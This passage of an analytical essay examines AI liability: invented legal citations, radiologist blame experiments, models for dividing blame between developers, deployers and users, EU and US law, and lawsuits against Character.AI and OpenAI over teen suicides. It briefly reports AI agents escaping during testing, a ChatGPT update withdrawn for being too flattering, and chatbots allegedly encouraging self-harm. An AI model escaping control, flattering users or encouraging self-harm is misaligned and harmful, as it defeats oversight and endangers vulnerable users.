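Researchers could get a better measure of invented citations in court filings by checking the filings themselves, without waiting for judges to notice errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did this for science. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 of the references in 2025 alone were invented. Researchers could then compare courts that raised their penalties with courts that didn't, as others have compared states with and without caps on malpractice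 damages. If invented citations fell faster where penalties rose, while lawyers everywhere had access to the same AI, that would be good evidence of deterrence. Until someone does this, the lawyers' record shows only that sanctions of a few thousand dollars do not eliminate invented citations.

### Doctors who can be blamed either way

A lawyer takes no legal risk by deleting a citation the AI invented. Doctors are in a harder position because the AI may be right, and a patient can sue whether they follow it or overrule it. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning may miss a cancer, while one who follows it may send a healthy patient for a biopsy.

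In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard treatment, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting its advice. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not protect the doctor in the same way. A doctor worried about lawsuits would have little reason to depart from standard care on an AI's advice, even if the AI were right.

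In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors read about a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 50% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed it, compared with 73% when the AI had caught it. For lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. Radiologists whose AI agreed with them were little better protected than those who used no AI.

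This gives radiologists a reason to follow an AI's warning even when they believe it is a false alarm, because overruling it leaves a record, while an unnecessary follow-up scan has few consequences for them. Blame could then lead to more defensive medicine without making radiologists look at images more carefully. The danger depends on what jurors know. When Bernstein and colleagues told jurors how often the AI raised false alarms, fewer sided with the patient in the brain bleed case.

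Blame may also depend on when the radiologist sees the AI's result. In a 2026 follow-up experiment by the same group, about 75% of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. A first reading without the AI also gives the radiologist an opinion to compare with the AI's result, so it could prevent mistakes as well as reduce blame. But it takes time, and a radiologist could sign off on the first reading after a brief glance. The experiment measured only how jurors react, so it cannot show whether patients would be safer.

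These participants read short descriptions and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate as a jury. Doctors may also know little about how juries react to AI. The studies therefore show what incentives the law might create. Researchers would still have to observe radiologists at work to learn how they respond.

### What users need in order to check

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who oversee AI must be able to tell when something is wrong and do something about it. Their employers must also give them enough time and resources, and make clear who is responsible for what. Otherwise, companies can appear to have a human in control when that person can't prevent harm.

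Time is the easiest of these to measure. A reviewer who must approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can check only 96 of them. A larger penalty might lead the reviewer to choose those 96 more carefully, but it wouldn't give the reviewer time to check the other 304. In the Delaware case, the judge found that a third lawyer, acting as local counsel, had also broken professional rules, but did not fine him. The lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

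*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, reports that research on whether people defer more to machines under time pressure is inconclusive. But even a reviewer who doesn't defer needs those five minutes to check the AI's work.

Users also need evidence that doesn't come from the AI. Skitka's students had reliable gauges, and lawyers have databases of real cases. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes users who follow a machine without checking contrary evidence within easy reach from users who know of such evidence and follow the machine anyway. It plausibly links the first kind of user to negligence, but that argument depends on the evidence being easy to reach. A recruiter who sees only a score of 82%, without the CV, has nothing to check the score against.

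A right to override the AI is of little use if overriding it takes much more work than accepting its recommendation or counts against the employee. Suppose an employee can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a page to override it. Each override then takes perhaps half an hour, and the employee may also have to explain a missed target. An employer who wants employees to really check the AI's work could ask for a short reason whether they accept or override, and stop counting overrides against them.

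Even users who check an AI's work well can become less careful as they get used to the system. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes research in which AI that gave direct answers encouraged people to rely on it more over time, and they then missed even obvious errors. Employers could counter this by occasionally inserting known mistakes into the AI's output and telling users afterwards which ones they missed. That would remind users that the AI can be wrong, as the warning did in the hiring experiment, and show them which mistakes they tend to miss before those mistakes cause harm.

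Some AI outputs are impractical to check. A manager who asks an AI to summarise 10,000 customer complaints can confirm a few quotations, but can't tell whether the summary left out an important complaint without reading most of the 10,000. If the manager will be blamed for omissions, they can redo the work, stop using the tool or accept the risk. The manager can't make the summary practical to check alone, but the developer could help by having the tool link each claim to the complaints behind it and list the complaints it left out.

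## How should blame be divided among developer, deployer and user?

When a developer, a deployer and a user could each prevent a harm, economists usually advise making the one who could prevent it at the lowest cost, called the least-cost avoider, pay for the harm. Identifying that party can be hard with AI because one developer may supply the same model to thousands of deployers. A fix too expensive for any single deployer may cost little per deployer if it protects them all.

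Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 small companies run customer-service chatbots on one developer's model, and each expects its bot's mistakes to cause $400 of losses a year. The developer could halve the losses from all the bots by spending $100,000 a year on retraining the model. Or each deployer could halve the losses from its own bot by spending $300 a year on checking the bot's answers.

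| Precaution | Total cost | Losses prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's fix | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| A check by every deployer | $300,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 |

The developer is the least-cost avoider, meaning it can prevent the harm for less than anyone else. If it had to pay for all the losses, it would spend $100,000 on a fix that saves it $200,000. If courts instead make it pay 40% and the deployers 60%, the fix saves the developer only $80,000, so it doesn't make it. Each deployer could run a $300 check, but that would save it only $120, so the deployers don't act either. The companies together pay for all the harm, but none of them prevents it. The developer would break even on the fix if its share were 50%.

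If the check cost $50, the deployers would be the least-cost avoiders, because they could prevent $200,000 of losses for $50,000. Once they were all checking, the developer's fix would prevent only another $100,000 of losses, which is what it costs. So a court can't judge one company's precaution without knowing what precautions the others are taking.

A 40% share for the developer may also reflect a mistake about fault. By Hand's formula, a deployer can reasonably skip a $300 check worth $200, but a developer is at fault for skipping a $100,000 fix worth $200,000. A court applying the formula correctly would put all the fault on the developer. The developer would then owe up to $400,000 a year without the fix and nothing with it, so it would buy the fix. Its share falls to 40% if the court wrongly decides that the deployers should have checked too. Jurors who tend to blame the nearest human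 could easily make that mistake.

### When contracts correct a bad division

The companies could also solve the problem themselves by adjusting the price. When the developer pays 40% of the losses, the fix saves it $80,000 and saves each deployer $120. If the developer makes the fix and raises its yearly price by $60, it collects another $60,000 and gains $40,000 overall, while each deployer gains $60. If the law instead made the deployers pay for all the losses, the fix would save each of them $200, and the developer could charge more for it.

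The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain easily, they will agree on the efficient precaution whoever the law makes responsible, and the law affects only who pays whom. Nguyen and colleagues similarly leave the division of blame for AI harms between developer and deployer largely to contract law, because both are probably companies that can negotiate before a harm or settle after it. This reasoning fits a bank buying a model from OpenAI better than a small shop that accepts the developer's standard terms.

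If the chatbots' customers can't make anyone pay for the harm, neither the developer nor the deployers gain from the fix, so they won't bargain for it. Making the companies pay for the whole harm therefore matters more than dividing the payment precisely, at least when they can negotiate.

Contracts can undo the division a court chooses. A developer assigned 40% of the damages pays nothing if its terms require deployers to reimburse it. It then gains from making its model safer only if deployers can tell that the model is safer. Companies also pass losses on to their customers, who can watch what an AI agent does with their money but can't retrain it. JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the customer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

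Contracts can also move liability towards the party that controls the risk. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright lawsuits over what its AI produced. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, suggest that such a promise can commit a company to preventing infringements, since the company will pay for them. In the chatbot example, a developer that promised to cover 60% of all losses would save $120,000 by making the fix, so deployers could trust it to do so without inspecting the model themselves.

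### Why the developer may still do too little

A developer that sells to everyone at one price can add the cost of a fix to that price. Raising the money is harder if it needs a separate agreement with each deployer. Suppose it asks each deployer for $20 towards the $20,000 it is short. A deployer that refuses still gets the safer model if the other 999 pay, and its own $20 makes almost no difference to whether the fix happens. If many deployers free-ride in this way, the fix goes unfunded, even though each of them would have gained $100.

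*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related problem in which one developer supplies several competing deployers, and accidents cost the deployers money through penalties or lost reputation. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. It then negotiates a fee with each deployer, and each deployer decides how much more to spend on safety.

The developer pays for a fix before it negotiates fees with the deployers. A deployer can therefore keep part of the benefit and offer the rest as a higher fee. If the developer in the example can collect only 40% of the deployers' $200,000 saving, it would earn $80,000 from a $100,000 fix, so it doesn't make the fix. The deployers would gain by jointly paying more, but they negotiate separately. Tsoy suggests that subsidizing the developer might help.

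Deployers, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each gains customers by having fewer accidents than its rivals. The extra spending isn't necessarily wasteful, since the industry's profit doesn't include the benefits to customers.

Tsoy also considers making the developer share liability. If a regulator merely divides existing costs between the developer and the deployers, the developer raises its fees to cover its share, and nobody changes how much they spend on safety. But liability for harm that previously cost the companies nothing increases safety spending if they can prevent much of that harm. If they can't, it may reduce safety spending by making the whole business less profitable.

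This is a more detailed version of Coase's argument, and it depends on similar assumptions. The companies know how safe the AI model is, and in this version they also negotiate how much safety work the deployer will do. Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors that more safety training can reduce, such as bad advice, but not catastrophes.

### How a weak rule for deployers can backfire

Lawmakers often prefer to regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can make a product less safe. In their simplest model, a developer raises a product's safety from zero to β₀, and a deployer then raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies agree on how to divide the revenue before either starts work. Their profits are

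developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

deployer: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ determine how fast each company's costs rise. The table applies these formulas with r, c₀ and c₁ all equal to 1 and the revenue split equally.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
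|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer's product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.40, though meant to raise safety, lowers it by a fifth from the 0.50 the product reaches without a rule. The developer now knows that the deployer must reach 0.40 whatever happens. If the developer does nothing, the deployer spends 0.16 on safety to earn 0.20, which is just worth doing. The developer then receives 0.20 for no effort, more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it leaves the deployer to meet the minimum alone.

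Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule for deployers will backfire in this way. A minimum at or above the original 0.50 can't backfire, but one set too high could drive the companies out of the market.

The last row of the table shows why companies might welcome a stricter rule if it binds both of them. Each company pays for all of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work brings in, so both do too little. Both would earn more if they both did more, but neither can rely on the other to keep a promise to do so unless a rule penalizes breaking it.

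In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a safety minimum for deployers never reduces the developer's safety spending. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters a lot. In Tsoy's model, a developer that leaves safety work to its customers cannot charge them as much, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model it has already secured half of the revenue. Buying access to an AI model month by month is closer to Tsoy's case, and a long-term revenue-sharing deal is closer to Laufer and colleagues' case.

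Both papers examine safety rules that are always enforced, not lawsuits. But a negligence standard can work like a minimum safety rule, because a deployer that meets it owes nothing. If courts asked only whether deployers had done modest testing, developers might leave that testing to them. Strict liability for deployers carries less of this risk, because they would still pay for accidents that happened despite the testing and so would have a reason to pay more for a safer model.

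### When users can't tell how accurate the AI is

Both those models assume that the deployer can see how safe the developer's product is. De Chiara and colleagues assume the deployer can't, and ask whether the developer or the user should pay when an AI's false answer harms someone else.

The user might be an engineer deciding whether to build a bridge from an AI's design. The AI sometimes bases its advice on false information, and the advice is then no better than a coin toss. The user can pay to check the advice, but a check catches only some of these cases. The developer can make the AI more accurate, but users see only the general state of the technology, not how much this developer has spent on accuracy.

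If the user is liable, they decide correctly when to check and when to go ahead, because they bear all the consequences. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it can't charge more for an improvement nobody can see and doesn't pay for the mistakes. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the user may stop checking and take more risks because someone else will pay.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that user liability can be better only when it leads users to make checks that are worth their cost. The next table shows the results of their formulas for numbers they chose as an illustration, not as estimates for any real AI system.

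| How often the AI's advice rests on sound information, before the developer improves it | Better rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 14% | Neither, since nobody uses the AI |
| 14% to 65% | User liability, because users check |
| 65% to 89% | Developer liability, though liable users would still check |
| More than 89% | Developer liability, since users wouldn't check under either rule |

The right division of blame can change as AI improves. A human check prevents a lot of harm when the AI is often wrong, but little when it is rarely wrong. At that point, liability at least gives the developer a reason to fix the remaining errors. The time a check takes also matters. A lawyer can confirm in minutes that a case exists, so blaming lawyers for invented citations makes sense even if their chatbots are fairly accurate. Checking a summary of 10,000 complaints takes so long that it makes more sense to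 blame the developer.

One compromise is to make the developer pay only if the user checked the AI's work. Users would then check more, but sometimes just to escape blame, which is a form of defensive practice. If nobody can prove what a check revealed, a user might even find that the AI was wrong, go ahead anyway and leave the developer to pay. Another compromise is to split the damages, which gives both parties some incentive to prevent harm, but gives neither the full incentive.

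The case for developer liability is weaker if users can see how accurate each AI system is. De Chiara and colleagues show that user liability then works perfectly, because users will pay more for a more accurate system. They note that a 2005 paper by Hay and Spier reached a similar result for ordinary products when users can afford the damages. If users can't, it may be best to make the manufacturer pay the shortfall. Independent testing of AI models could therefore change who should be liable, as long as the tests measure the errors that matter to a particular user.

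### Pilots and aircraft manufacturers

Some evidence from small aircraft suggests that protecting a manufacturer from lawsuits can make users more careful. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most lawsuits against the manufacturer of a small plane once the plane was 18 years old. If the threat of those lawsuits had been preventing accidents, planes should have become more dangerous after they reached that age.

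Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that planes became less likely to have an accident once they passed the age limit for suing the manufacturer. They also found evidence that pilots and owners took more care. They argue that product liability partly protects users against the cost of an accident, so users do less to avoid one. A pilot whose family could no longer collect from the manufacturer had more reason to maintain the plane and avoid risky flights.

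This is surprising, since pilots already risk their lives, but it fits the evidence that compulsory car insurance increased road deaths. It also supports De Chiara and colleagues' concern that users become less careful when the manufacturer will pay.

We can learn much less from the study about manufacturers. They had designed and built these planes at least 18 years earlier, so ending their liability for them could hardly make the original design worse. They also remained liable for newer planes. An AI developer can usually change its model after release, and every deployer that uses the model through the developer's servers gets the change. The closest AI equivalent to an 18-year-old plane is a model that people have downloaded and run themselves, which the developer can no longer fix. Even then, exempting the developer from the start would remove a reason to make the model safe before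 releasing it.

### When one of the companies can't pay

Dividing responsibility is also of limited use if some of the parties have no money. Under proportionate liability, each party pays only its own share. One party may have to pay the whole award under joint and several liability, but it can usually seek reimbursement from the others.

Nguyen and colleagues give an extreme example. A victim loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault, a rich defendant is also 1% at fault, and a much poorer defendant is 98% at fault. Under proportionate liability, the rich defendant owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. The rules differ mainly when a defendant can't pay, because if the poorer defendant could reimburse the rich one for its share, each defendant would end up paying the same amount under either rule.

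In the chatbot example, suppose the losses fall on customers, and half of the deployers would go bankrupt before paying any damages. Under proportionate liability, the developer still pays 40%, the solvent deployers pay 30%, and the customers bear the other 30%. Under joint and several liability, the developer also covers the bankrupt deployers, so its share rises to 70%. The fix then saves the developer $140,000, so the developer buys it.

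This works because the developer can prevent the harm most cheaply. If deployers could prevent it more cheaply, the developer would be paying for their carelessness. It might then require deployers to carry insurance, which could help if the insurer checks their precautions. Or it could refuse to serve small companies, much as DuPont refused to supply implant makers.

Joint and several liability can also protect the careless party from paying, as it seems to have done for doctors whose patients could collect from the hospital. Similarly, a deployer has less reason to take care if victims always collect from a richer developer that never seeks reimbursement. The rule is most useful when the party that can pay can also reduce the risk, directly or by setting conditions for the others.

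### The EU's new product liability law

European law is about to put more responsibility on companies that make AI. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Member states have until that date to write it into national law.

The directive's text, published by the Council of the EU, treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. Victims must show that the product was defective, but needn't prove that anyone was careless. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the product, or substantially modifies it and puts it back on the market. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's maker is also liable. So if a company sells a chatbot under its own brand but runs it on another firm's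 model, a victim harmed by a defect in the model could pursue both firms.

These companies are jointly and severally liable. A company that pays the victim can seek reimbursement from the others under national law, so contracts can affect who pays in the end, but they cannot limit what the companies owe the victim. The directive also takes some account of control, since a component maker can escape liability if the defect came from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. A developer could use this defence if its model was sound but a deployer had instructed the developer to build something unsafe.

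The directive also limits excuses based on human error. A warning can't make a defective product safe in law, and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, including a user's loss of concentration. If a defective AI system and a careless user together injure a bystander, the user's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the bystander. That should help prevent moral crumple zones. The victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award.

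Victims also get help proving their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. These rules should make companies more likely to pay for the harm they cause. But a company can generally still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may matter for AI systems whose makers don't fully understand them.

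The main weakness is the range of losses it covers. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. The directive doesn't cover:

- purely financial losses;
- discrimination or breaches of privacy, on their own;
- property or data that people use only for work, and even data with mixed use in some cases;
- losses suffered by companies.

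If the chatbots in the example gave wrong advice about refunds, their customers would lose only money. The directive would give neither the developer nor the deployers any reason to prevent such errors, however well it divides responsibility for injuries. Other laws might help, such as contract law or a national negligence rule, but the customers would not have the directive's advantages. This gap is large because many AI systems handle money, job applications and personal information.

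### The dispute over a second EU law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have filled part of this gap. De Chiara and colleagues describe it as more general and as covering a broad range of damage. It would have made negligence claims easier, for instance by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law.

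In October 2026, the European Parliament argued over whether to bring back a proposal for AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

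The charger is a poor example of the gap in the law, because the new Product Liability Directive would already cover an AI system that set fire to someone's home. The argument is stronger when hiring software unfairly rejects someone or an AI agent loses someone's savings. Kokalari's answer doesn't help these people, because the AI Act mainly covers what companies must do before harm occurs, and lawmakers have delayed a core part of it. Companies also need some other reason to take precautions that the Act doesn't require.

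Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development. This would address a second gap, since a manufacturer can avoid liability under the Product Liability Directive by proving that it hadn't put the product on the market or into service. The directive might therefore not cover an AI agent that escapes during a test. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses this problem and the difficulty of dividing responsibility between companies with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member who supports new rules. The withdrawn proposal is only a starting point on both issues. Even if it made negligence easier to prove, a victim would still have to identify who was negligent.

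### Colorado's and California's rules

Nguyen and colleagues report that in 2026 Colorado replaced its earlier AI Act with a law that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law covers discrimination, one of the harms the European directive omits. It applies to claims under the state's discrimination law when an automated system materially influenced an important decision about someone.

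This rule should work well if courts can tell who was able to prevent the discrimination. Employers usually can't inspect the hiring software they rent, so a biased model should be mainly the developer's fault. An employer that tells the software to reject anyone with a gap in their career has more control over the result. But courts may find the employer's decision easier to examine than the developer's training methods. If courts put 60% of the fault on employers for failing to find a hidden flaw, the developer may again have too little reason to fix it.

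California has a more limited rule, AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would fail under this rule.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that they couldn't have foreseen it or blame another party, as when a deployer blames the developer or a developer blames the user. The law keeps blame from going to the AI when it should give some person or company a reason to act, but it doesn't help a court choose which one. It also doesn't stop jurors from moving the AI's share of the blame to the victim.

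### Google's defence that users can check

A Munich court had to decide whether Google should be excused for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, because users could check them. The summaries had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. One summary wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under changing names (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). On 28 May 2026 the court granted an interim injunction, temporarily ordering Google to stop making the false claims.

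German courts had given search engines some protection because they mainly point to other people's pages. The Munich court held that this protection didn't apply to an AI Overview, since it is Google's own new content, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court rejected Google's argument that people can verify the summary for themselves.

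The court also found that Google could compare the summary with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The publishers had complained in a lawyer's letter, by email and through Google's online form, but Google still hadn't checked.

The ruling makes sense as a way to prevent harm, whatever its basis in German law. If 10,000 readers each spend five minutes checking the summary, together they spend more than 800 hours on a task that Google could do once. Most of them also have little reason to check, because the publisher suffers if they believe the false claim. Google both built the AI and offered it to the public, so the court didn't need to divide the blame between a developer and a deployer.

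Google's defense was weakest after the complaints, when it knew exactly which summary to examine. Checking every summary before anyone complains would cost far more. But Google can reduce errors without checking each summary, such as by improving the model or not generating summaries that accuse a business of fraud. Holding Google directly responsible gives it a reason to look for the cheapest way to reduce errors.

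The ruling has limited force so far. It is a temporary order from a regional court, it didn't award damages, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The ruling's reasoning doesn't excuse some users, such as a lawyer who copies an invented case from an AI Overview into a court filing.

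## Have companies changed their AI products after being blamed?

The Munich court could order Google to stop making particular false claims, but other people are safer only if a company changes its product. Makers of chatbots and driver-assistance systems have faced the most lawsuits over deaths, so they are the best cases for checking whether companies make such changes.

A company blamed for an AI harm can change how the system behaves, restrict who can use it, or just add a warning or a contract term. Changing the system usually prevents the most harm, though restricting access may work better if nobody knows how to make the system safe.

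### The families' suits

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, many of them created by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and the two founders of Character Technologies. A federal judge in the case accepted that a chatbot app could be a product.

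In her May 2025 ruling, the judge pointed to the app's alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). A company can add both, so the ruling gave other chatbot makers some idea of what a court might expect. She did not decide whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, and such protection could still defeat many of these claims.

Garcia's January 2026 settlement with the company became final in October, along with those in three other family suits against it. The terms are not on the public docket. Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

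In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, the first major case of this kind against the company. By December 2026, their suit was one of 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The table lists the main changes that the two companies announced after the first suit.

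| Date | Change | Kind of change | Recent pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI promises a clearer notice that its characters aren't real people, and an alert after an hour's use | Warning | Garcia sues the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a more cautious model for under-18s | System | Two Texas parents sue the same week |
| September 2025 | OpenAI lets parents block certain hours and features, and alerts them if a child seems in acute distress | Access and warning | Raine's parents sue a month earlier; a federal regulator opens an inquiry |
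| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Access | The same inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls | System and access | Florida sues in June; Meta settles child-safety claims in August |

### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

The first two changes came too soon after a lawsuit for the filing to have prompted all the work. A company can write a warning in a day but needs at least a week to build and test a new model. Character.AI said in October 2024 that it had been investing in safety for the previous six months. It may have made the changes because it expected a lawsuit, which would still be a response to blame, or it may have planned them anyway.

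By autumn 2025, Character.AI was also under pressure from regulators and lawmakers. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children from harm by chatbots. In October California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Two senators then proposed banning such chatbots for minors, and Character.AI announced its own limit on minors' use the next day. The company attributed its decision to news reports and questions from regulators.

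That explanation may be true, but a company facing lawsuits has little reason to say that they prompted a change. American courts generally don't let claimants use a later fix as proof that the original product was defective. They may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that the fix was possible if the company denies it. So a company's lawyers would prefer that the company describe a change as part of its normal safety work.

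Bad publicity can be enough to make a company change its system. In April 2025, four months before the Raine suit, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because users complained that it made ChatGPT too flattering. That August, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. About two weeks later, Meta said it was training the chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or suicide with teenagers. Garcia and the Raines had not sued Meta, though it was already fighting state lawsuits over its social networks.

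Before Garcia sued, Anthropic already required users of its chatbot to be adults, though only as a contract term. At least one rival therefore restricted access before facing a lawsuit over a death.

Comparing companies that were sued with rivals that weren't could also understate the effect of lawsuits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company facing a lawsuit reduces dangerous replies from 10 to 4 per thousand risky conversations, while its rival reduces them from 10 to 6. A difference-in-differences comparison, like those in the malpractice studies, assumes that the lawsuit didn't affect the rival, so it would attribute a reduction of only two per thousand to the lawsuit. But the rival may have improved because it feared being sued next, which is how lawsuits deter companies that haven't been sued. If so, the threat of lawsuits reduced dangerous replies by six per thousand at the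 first company and four at the second.

Internal records could show when engineers started work on each change and why. A trial might have made some of them public, but the Garcia case ended without one.

### Did harm to chatbot users fall?

No published measurement shows that these changes reduced deaths or injuries. The closest evidence is about what chatbots say. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated model gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. But OpenAI designed the test and decided which answers counted as acceptable, and a better answer doesn't always prevent an injury.

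A reporter also tried Character.AI in October 2026 and couldn't reproduce the behaviour that Kentucky's attorney general describes in a lawsuit, such as encouraging users to starve themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). This is a good sign, but a few informal conversations could easily miss a rare failure. Some of the conversations in Kentucky's complaint took place in 2025, after Character.AI had introduced its more cautious model for teenagers. If the allegations are accurate, that change was not enough to stop the behaviour.

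A safeguard that reacts only to explicit talk of suicide could also miss some dangerous conversations. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father, is suing OpenAI over the suicide of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

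Age limits have a different weakness. A large group of state attorneys general argue that Character.AI's limit covers only users the company correctly identifies as minors, that teenagers can get around it, and that it doesn't apply to a feature called Stories (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). By March 2025, people who said they were under 18 had created 2.1 million of the company's 21.6 million US accounts. If minors had created another million accounts by claiming to be adults, a limit based on stated age would miss about a third of minors' accounts. Teenagers who lose access may move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

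The number of lawsuits can't show whether these changes reduced harm either. Families often sue long after a death, and publicity about one case encourages others to sue. Researchers would need to know how many serious incidents occur per million hours of use, both before and after each change and at a company that made no change. The companies hold much of this information.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

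Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and will close its service if it can't find a suitable buyer, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The update attributes the bankruptcy to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", so liability may have contributed, but it isn't the only cause given.

Character.AI's accounts suggest that lawsuits were not its main problem. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, according to 404 Media's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It would therefore have lost money even if nobody had sued. Legal costs made the losses worse, and the threat of more claims may have discouraged investors.

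The bankruptcy also puts the company's safety changes at risk. The attorneys general point out that its limit on under-18s is voluntary and that a buyer could remove it. They want any buyer to check ages properly and to remove characters that claim to be doctors, therapists or lawyers. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board alleged that one character had posed as a licensed doctor.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

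Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026, and eight others followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. (California's suit in November is about agents that escaped during testing.)

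As in California's case, OpenAI could respond by making vaguer promises instead of making ChatGPT safer. But Florida also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public, and wants a court to order OpenAI to remove the danger. Changing its advertising alone wouldn't satisfy such an order.

OpenAI says it has already built protections for teenagers and works with outside experts. It also says teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average could hide heavy use by the few who are most at risk. If 99 teenagers spent ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spent five hours, the average would be about 13 minutes.

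OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens in August, after Florida sued it and before eight other states did, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida's suit may have sped up the release. But Meta agreed that same month to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, which gave every company with teenage users a reason to review its safeguards.

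Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and OpenAI has called for industry-wide rules. Both have a commercial reason to want this, since a company that restricts its product alone may lose users to rivals. That risk is also a reason to think that suing companies one at a time will produce weaker safeguards than a rule for all of them.

### Suing Sam Altman personally

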